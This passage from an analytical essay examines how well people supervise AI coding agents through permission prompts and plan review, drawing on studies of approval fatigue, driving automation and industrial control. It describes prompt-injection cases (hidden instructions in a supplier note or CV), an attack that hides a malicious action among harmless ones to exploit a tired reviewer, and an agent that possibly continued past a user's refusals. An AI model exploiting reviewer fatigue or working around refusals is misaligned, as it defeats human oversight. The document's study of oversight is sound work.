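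The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, instead of six. The commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too, which weakens the common argument for keeping a person involved because people notice what software misses.

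The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

### How well the experiment represents real work

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design is a bigger source of doubt.

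The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and lacked the project knowledge that makes a user's approval valuable. This probably matters less for clearly dangerous commands than it would for a request like "cancel my job".

It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduced, calls them "paid developers". Someone may approve a command because they don't understand it, which is a different problem from inattention.

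Participants paid for a session have a reason to finish quickly. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than they would be in their normal work.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations of the result. About one tester in seven may read everything carefully, in which case a minority of users could rely on manual approval and would have good reason to keep it. Or every tester may notice about one dangerous command in seven, in which case hardly anyone could rely on it.

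Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. A reviewer that works from a list of things to block is well suited to catching clearly dangerous commands. But auto mode did worse in the March test on real overreach, where the danger often depended on what the user had agreed to, and Anthropic has no comparable figure for people on those cases. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

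A developer working on a familiar project would probably catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught. But they would need to catch more than six times as many as the testers to match auto mode on this test.

### Prompts that show the consequences

People have done much better in experiments with different prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

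In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

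Hossain and colleagues divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
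| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, people who saw the last version were told that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, because after statistical adjustment the results are compatible with a large benefit or a small disadvantage.

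People took about 17 seconds longer to answer the fullest prompt than the simplest one, which costs $0.28 at $60 an hour. If a deletion has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000, catching another 31% of harmful actions would be worth about $3.08, far more than the extra time costs. This estimate assumes that people would do as well when danger was rare, and it ignores the cost of refusing more harmless requests.

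The first assumption is doubtful, because someone who finds that half of the requests are unsafe has good reason to read the next one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also reports an experiment in which people blocked 59.6% of overreach, far more than 13.6%. Its plain-language prompts covered 18 everyday actions, seven of them overreach. Neither experiment varied the share of dangerous requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from clearer prompts and how much from people expecting trouble.

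People who have no particular reason to expect trouble can miss a lot outside coding too. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attack had compromised, in nine scenarios including recruitment, healthcare and email. For example, a note hidden in a job applicant's CV could bias the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. Experts were more easily deceived than others in some scenarios, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the experts' trust in the agent's method. Participants were trying to finish a task and weren't answering permission prompts, so the study measures how often people become suspicious unprompted.

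Reports of real damage suggest that unclear prompts matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review failed in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions run automatically, without review. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

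### Whether people review bigger questions better

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. In March, Anthropic had reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts.

Anthropic argues that the 97% approval rate suggests many users approve reflexively, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Users who refuse 3% would then be refusing many harmless commands too, perhaps because they want the agent to try something else. The 97% is worrying because people in the experiment also approved most of the dangerous commands.

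A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user sees it before the agent starts. "Delete old branches from the server" is easier to question in a plan than the equivalent Git command is in the middle of a task. Plans are also less frequent than commands, so reading them interrupts the work less often.

But a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or wanting more detail. Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites another system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the coding plans they received.

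Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten people who use coding agents and found that some reviewed plans superficially. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

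Even a careful reader can miss a problem that the plan doesn't mention. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. Agents also don't always follow the plans they are given, so approving a safe plan doesn't guarantee safe actions.

Felder and colleagues built a tool to improve plan review. It sets out the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts of the plan. In a test with 16 developers, those using the tool devoted a larger share of their changes to what the software should do and how to check it. They felt more in control but spent longer reviewing. The test supports the idea that people review a plan more usefully when it is better organised, but it didn't measure how many dangerous actions they caught.

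Users object to an agent's work more often than they refuse its commands. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses records of real coding sessions, reports that users pushed back on the agent's response to about 46% of their instructions and interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. People who approve nearly every command may therefore still be paying close attention to whether the agent is building what they want.

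Attention to finished work can decline as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

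Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving, and all four main agents in the study received updates during 2025. The drop in comments could also reflect better code, because reviewers have less to say about a change they are happy with. Even the most experienced reviewers approved far fewer pull requests than Claude Code users approve commands.

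People can also put effort into a review and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but these checks could fail to produce the evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

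Asking bigger questions seems to make people more willing to object. There is much weaker evidence that it helps them notice danger, because rejection rates include every kind of objection. Approving a plan is also a poor substitute for checking the commands that follow. If the plan is only to "clean up old branches", the agent can still choose the wrong ones to delete.

### What developers say about their own habits

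In two studies from autumn 2026, researchers asked developers how they decide on an agent's requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits.

| Habit | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
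| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Given how the paid testers behaved, it seems unlikely that nearly half of developers read prompts carefully. But the groups are different, and Salerno and colleagues found that care depends on the request. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Developers who say they read carefully could be telling the truth about risky requests while skimming the rest. But they would have to recognise a risky request while skimming, and most of the testers approved a command that should have stood out.

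Several interviewees explained why they had stopped reading. One found the process exhausting. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. A developer with a deadline three hours away described generating, testing and shipping the code without reading anything.

Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user expects, because each prompt covers one command and the user may object to the whole approach. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal.

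*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

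Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because code review and action approval are different tasks. Developers can return to a code change later and compare it with the original, but to approve an action they have to predict what a command will do while in the middle of other work, and the command's effects may never appear in the code.

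Among people who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may come across more problems, so this doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it does suggest that warning users won't be enough to make them read the prompts.

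Developers who inspected code changes line by line were somewhat more careful about several types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a concrete change gives people something to check, which fits Hossain and colleagues' results with fuller prompts.

The survey has important limitations. It relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. Approving a familiar command without studying it can also be reasonable, and Wu and colleagues didn't ask which commands people had already allowed through standing rules. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly or failed basic quality checks. The respondents included both volunteers and paid participants, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

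### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more permission prompts, is older than AI agents. According to Hossain and colleagues, Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people attended to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app. A later brain-imaging study, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that people's attention to a warning declines as it is repeated.

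The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like the same effect, but fatigue may not be the only cause. Unless the research company timed the dangerous command at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things fastest. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start.

Turan uses a simple model to explore what fatigue would mean for an agent that can choose when to ask. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, then becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews:

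*r*(*n*) = max(*f*, 1 − *s* × max(0, *n* − *C*))

- *r*(*n*) is the chance that the person catches a dangerous action at review number *n*.
- *C* is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to fall.
- *s* is the slope, the amount of reliability they lose with each further review.
- *f* is the floor, below which their reliability never falls.

Suppose the capacity is 25 reviews, the slope is 0.02 and the floor is 0.2. At the 60th review, the person is 35 reviews past their capacity, so their reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.3. From the 65th review onwards, they catch one dangerous action in five.

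This means that a prompt about a harmless action has a hidden cost. It uses up some of the attention the person will need later. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which ten are dangerous and spread evenly through the session. An automated filter could ask the person about all of them, or only about the 40 that look riskiest. If those 40 include eight of the dangerous actions, Turan's formula gives these results:

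| Policy | Dangerous actions the person sees | Caught | Let through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask about all 100 actions | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Ask about the riskiest 40 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Asking less is safer here even though two dangerous actions never reach the person. This result depends on how many of the dangerous actions the filter includes in the prompts. If the 40 prompts included only five of them, the person would catch 4.7, and asking about everything would be safer.

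Turan found the same pattern with the 125 coding actions used to compare simulated reviewers. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the person reviewed everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy referred 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39%. Turan didn't include fatigue in the other result, that sending almost everything to a person gave the smallest loss.

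An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's model, when a cautious filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A filter that sent 26% tired the reviewer more slowly, and the attack began to work only after about 100 harmless actions.

These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed how quickly people tire instead of measuring it, and presents the result as a reason to run a study with real people. If attention didn't decline with the number of prompts, asking about fewer actions would never catch more dangerous actions.

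Assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Suppose instead that reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewers asked about all 100 actions in the example would then catch 1.1 of the ten dangerous ones, and reviewers asked about only the riskiest 40 would catch 1.4. Fewer prompts would help, but more than eight of the ten dangerous actions would still get through.

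Putting more information in each prompt may therefore help more than showing fewer prompts. The volunteers who saw a clear statement of the consequences refused 76% of unsafe requests, compared with 45% for those who saw a conventional prompt. Few people would spend 33 seconds on each of a hundred prompts a day, which would take almost an hour, but they might do it for the occasional deletion or payment.

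## What the levels of driving automation show

Drivers have supervised partly automated cars for longer than developers have supervised coding agents, and regulators and insurers have records of what happens when drivers stop paying attention. Unlike makers of AI agents, the car industry also has an agreed scale that sets out what the person must do at each level of automation.

### Six levels

SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ in who controls the car, who watches the road and who takes over when the system fails.

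| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | Driver, when asked | Limited conditions |
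| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

The last column refers to the operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes as when and where a feature is designed to function. That might be a traffic jam on a motorway for one feature, or part of a city for a driverless taxi.

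The most important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. In both, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a Level 2 driver has to watch the road and be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system monitors the road and alerts the driver when they need to take over. SAE's older summary, *Automated driving*, calls this a "request to intervene" and says the driver is expected to respond promptly. A Level 4 system has to handle the situation even if nobody responds.

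The manufacturer assigns the level when it designs the feature. The driver decides when to switch the feature on, and at Level 2 must also judge whether conditions are suitable, as Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* explains. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines the level by the role the design expects of each party, regardless of what they actually do, so a Level 2 system remains Level 2 even if the driver reads a book while using it. Claude Code users have more choice than drivers, because they can change modes to have a model do the reviewing.

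### Autopilot and the drivers who stopped watching

Tesla's Autopilot, which Tesla classed as Level 2, combined lane-keeping with cruise control that kept a distance from the car ahead. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three groups.

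| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---:|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver's steering turned off lane-keeping, apparently by accident | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes included all 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to assess visibility, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. Investigators examined drivers' responses in 135 crashes, and in 82% of them the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

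These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. Autopilot measured small turning forces on the steering wheel, which can show that a driver's hands are on the wheel but not that the driver is watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because it combined a weak check with few restrictions on using the system.

The accidental steering crashes had a different cause. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, and if the driver overcame that resistance, lane-keeping switched off while cruise control stayed on. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Agents can also leave users unsure about what is switched on, as with the tools that run outside Claude Code's sandbox.

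The investigation doesn't show whether drivers crashed more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla received automatic data mostly about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. NHTSA therefore relied mainly on the circumstances of the crashes, which show that many drivers weren't supervising.

### The recall and what followed

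In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million US cars with Autopilot, accepting that the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. According to Teslarati, the update added checks when drivers turned on lane-keeping or used it away from suitable highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

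Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received it (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Part of the fix was optional and off by default, and drivers who turned it on could easily turn it off again. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many drivers used the optional part.

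NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" suggested that drivers weren't in control, whereas other companies used words such as "assist". In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found the name misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using it in its California marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had already discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026, leaving buyers to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

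FSD does more of the driving than Autopilot did, but the driver must still supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that poor visibility was impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Level 2 drivers aren't supposed to wait for a warning, but one who had come to rely on warnings would have had almost no time to react.

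In June, a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving such systems. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more crashes from partly redacted federal records. A report that a system was on doesn't show that it caused the crash. Turning the count into a rate would also require knowing how far people drove with these systems on.

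Tesla has begun to remove the supervisor. In September 2026, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over. NHTSA has opened a review of how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

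IIHS (2024), the insurers' research institute, found little evidence that supervised automation makes driving safer overall, a benefit that might make some inattention acceptable.

IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crash rates for several years of Nissan and BMW cars. At first, Nissan's partial automation looked useful. Rogues with it rear-ended other vehicles 62% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while Rogues with only collision warning and automatic emergency braking did so 49% less often.

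But the extra benefit was larger on roads where drivers would rarely use partial automation. According to *Convenience or safety system?*, adding it to emergency braking was associated with 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways and similar roads, where people tend to use it, and 43% fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible. Rogues with partial automation often had better headlights, for example, and the difference in crashes where cars left their lane was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on those crashes.

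The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The data also didn't show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. The study therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but it gives no good reason to count on one.

The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. The system brakes only when a collision seems likely, and IIHS reports that most drivers leave such features on. However, 60% of drivers in an Australian study had disabled some safety system (Hines, 2026, *New IAG study*). An automated reviewer for an agent also works in the background, but in auto mode it often replaces the person, whereas emergency braking backs up a person who is already driving.

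### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Drivers may learn to respond to a car's attention reminders without paying more attention to the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

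If a driver ignored the first reminder, the car gave stronger warnings and eventually slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64% because drivers had learned to respond in time. But around the reminders, they looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving and more often had both hands off the wheel. A company that measured only the stronger warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

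About half of the warnings went to people who had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. People learn from false alarms like these to give the response the system requires. When nearly every command is harmless, developers learn to press Enter at approval prompts, much as these drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

A related study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo with partial automation. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more when the system was on, even after Volvo updated its reminders. Drivers using the updated version were distracted more than 30% of the time. Both studies were small and used older cars, and neither measured how many crashes the distraction caused.

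Letting people make small corrections may help more. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to sharing the steering with the system were more willing to step in during difficult situations than drivers whose systems switched off when they steered. This supports letting users attach a correction when they refuse an agent's command, because they might put off correcting the agent if every correction meant starting again.

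### Driverless taxis

A Level 4 service doesn't depend on a passenger's attention. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo taxis with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the taxis were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Teoh and colleagues couldn't directly compare the official counts because driverless car companies have to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turns into a car park (Carrier Management, 2026). Including minor scrapes for the taxis but not for people would have made the taxis look much worse. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They judged only 22% of all the Level 4 crashes,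 including those with a person at the wheel, to be definitely or possibly reportable.

The taxis had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), and the results differed between cities.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---:|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

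IIHS urged caution about the Austin figure. The study compared the taxis with human drivers in general, including people who were drunk, tired or distracted, so it doesn't show that they are safer than careful drivers. It also didn't compare the taxis with people supervising Level 2 systems. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with paid testers has a similar limitation.

The results also apply only where Waymo operates. By the summer of 2026, it served parts of 11 US cities, a combined area slightly larger than Rhode Island, according to Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS*. Smart Cities Dive reports that even there, its cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and blocked emergency vehicles. The crash rate can stay low despite failures like these if they rarely cause a collision. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's software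 fix for the school bus problem, according to CBT News.

### What carries over to agents

People supervising a car or a coding agent pay less attention when they rarely need to act. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, and laboratory studies of people supervising automated equipment have found a similar loss of awareness.

A more reliable agent could therefore cause more harm if its user relaxes too much. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous commands a year and its wary user misses 20% of them, so two get through. A better agent proposes only four, but its user has stopped reading and misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did, so about 3.4 get through. The better agent is safer only if its user still catches more than half of the dangerous commands, or if something else checks them.

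J3016 also specifies who has to watch at each level, which agent settings don't always do. Manual mode resembles Level 2. Auto mode is closer to Level 3 because Claude Code calls the user back after its actions are repeatedly blocked. But auto mode may not stop for the high-stakes production changes that Anthropic wants users to review themselves, so a user who forgot to switch modes first might never see such a change. A default would be clearer if the agent always stopped for actions the user is supposed to review.

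The Autopilot recall also suggests that making the user responsible isn't enough. Drivers had a duty to watch the road, but NHTSA found Autopilot defective because Tesla could have foreseen that many wouldn't. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its users approve almost everything an agent proposes can't rely on their approval as its main protection.

Limits on where a system operates work better when something enforces them. Tesla advised against using Autopilot on slippery roads, but drivers could still turn it on there. Waymo's taxis stay within their service area. A sandbox similarly keeps an agent within its limits.

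The comparison is weaker on time, because a driver may have five seconds to react, while an agent waiting for approval can usually stay paused overnight. The hardest part of Level 3, getting a distracted person back in control within seconds, is therefore much less of a problem for agents. But the user still has to work out what the agent has done so far, and some work isn't safe to pause, such as a half-finished change to a live database.

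Many of an agent's mistakes can also be undone, unlike a collision. This is a reason to give agents more freedom than the driving evidence suggests when they work in a project under version control, but not when they send emails or make payments.

Driving is also one fairly fixed task. Waymo can drive millions of miles in the same few cities, and researchers can count crashes per mile. A coding agent's record is harder to interpret because it might tidy branches and then change a billing system on the same day. The address a taxi passenger gives is also usually much less ambiguous than an instruction like "clean up old branches".

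### The trouble with a single ladder

SAE International (2018) covers systems that drive "on a sustained basis", so emergency braking doesn't raise a car's level, even though there is better evidence that it prevents crashes than that Level 2 does. Numbered levels can therefore give the mistaken impression that each step up is safer.

Systems at the same level can also differ greatly. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 14 partial automation systems on how well they prevented misuse and kept drivers attentive. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. A buyer can tell from the label "Level 2" that the driver must watch, but not whether the car does anything effective to make sure of it.

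The levels apply to features, although people often use them for whole cars. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* notes that one car can have features at several levels. Newly Possible therefore classifies trips separately, by whether the person will have to drive the whole way, only when prompted, or not at all. This classification is more useful to someone who wants to know whether they can sleep on the way home.

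A single scale for agents, such as the five user roles Feng and colleagues propose, would have the same problems. With approvals switched off, Codex's read-only and full-access modes could receive the same level on such a scale, because the user is equally uninvolved in both.

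## What industrial control shows

Operators of power stations, refineries and undersea robots worked with partial automation long before most drivers did, and the best-known scale of autonomy comes from that work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that a person controls from the surface, and set out ten ways to divide a job between the operator and the computer. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for an AI agent.

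| Level | What the computer does | Nearest agent equivalent |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has fully worked out | An ordinary command line |
| 2 | Lists the options | A chatbot asked for ideas |
| 3 | Lists the options and recommends one | A chatbot asked for advice |
| 4 | Chooses an action, which the person may or may not take | A chatbot that writes a command for the user to paste |
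| 5 | **Acts if the person approves** | Claude Code's Manual mode; Codex at the sandbox boundary |
| 6 | **Acts unless the person objects in time** | An email agent that holds each message for a minute |
| 7 | **Acts, then always reports** | Auto mode; bypass mode; Codex inside its sandbox |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | An unattended agent with an activity log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it thinks the person should know | An unattended agent that sends only the updates it considers important |
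| 10 | Decides whether to act and whether to report | An always-on agent that sets its own tasks |

Levels 5 and 6 behave very differently when nobody is paying attention. If the developer has gone to lunch, an agent at level 5 waits and leaves the branches intact, while an agent at level 6 deletes them. Level 6 therefore suits actions that someone can reverse afterwards, or users who are reliably at their desks.

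The scale omits automated reviewers and sandboxes, as do Feng and colleagues' five roles, so auto mode and bypass mode both fall at level 7.

### A separate level for each part of the job

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. In a hospital, for example, software might flag a patient's abnormal readings and suggest a diagnosis but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. An automatic pump might then deliver the drug.

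Cleaning up old branches has the same four parts. The table compares Claude Code's Manual mode with a design in which the developer would choose the branches.

| Function | In this task | Manual mode | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | List the branches on the server | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing | Work out which are old and who last used them | Agent | Agent |
| Deciding | Pick the ones to delete | Agent | Developer, from a list |
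| Acting | Run the delete command | Agent, after approval | Agent |

Both designs interrupt the developer once. In Manual mode, the developer sees a finished command and can press Enter without thinking about any particular branch. In the other design, the developer has to look at the list to finish, and might notice that a colleague used one of the branches yesterday. This design moves the decision from level 5 to level 2 on the 1978 scale and leaves everything else automated.

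Some practitioners have given up on ranking systems by level. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report about airlines that wrote rigid levels into their policies for pilots. The airlines found that pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't follow a ranked order, and changed their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

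Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty in their own field. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes their attempt to work out how automated six nuclear power scenarios were, using records of which automatic devices had run and for how long. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used.

### Routine work and recovery from failure

More automation usually helps while it works and can make things worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

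For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results. A score of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
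| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments where the more automated version chose or carried out an action and the less automated one only supplied information. In those experiments, the score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The researchers suggest that people who choose the action themselves stay aware of the situation, so they cope better if they have to take over. This would favour letting the developer pick the branches from a list.

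However, only two of those six experiments measured recovery, and members of the same research team ran both. The scores also reflect only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a version that slowed recovery by ten seconds could score the same as one that slowed it by an hour.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, another experiment in the meta-analysis, doesn't fit the simple pattern. People were more aware of the situation and had less to do when the computer selected from the options. Performance was worse when the person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did it alone. A list that mixes the agent's suggestions with the developer's own might therefore work worse than one the agent prepares by itself.

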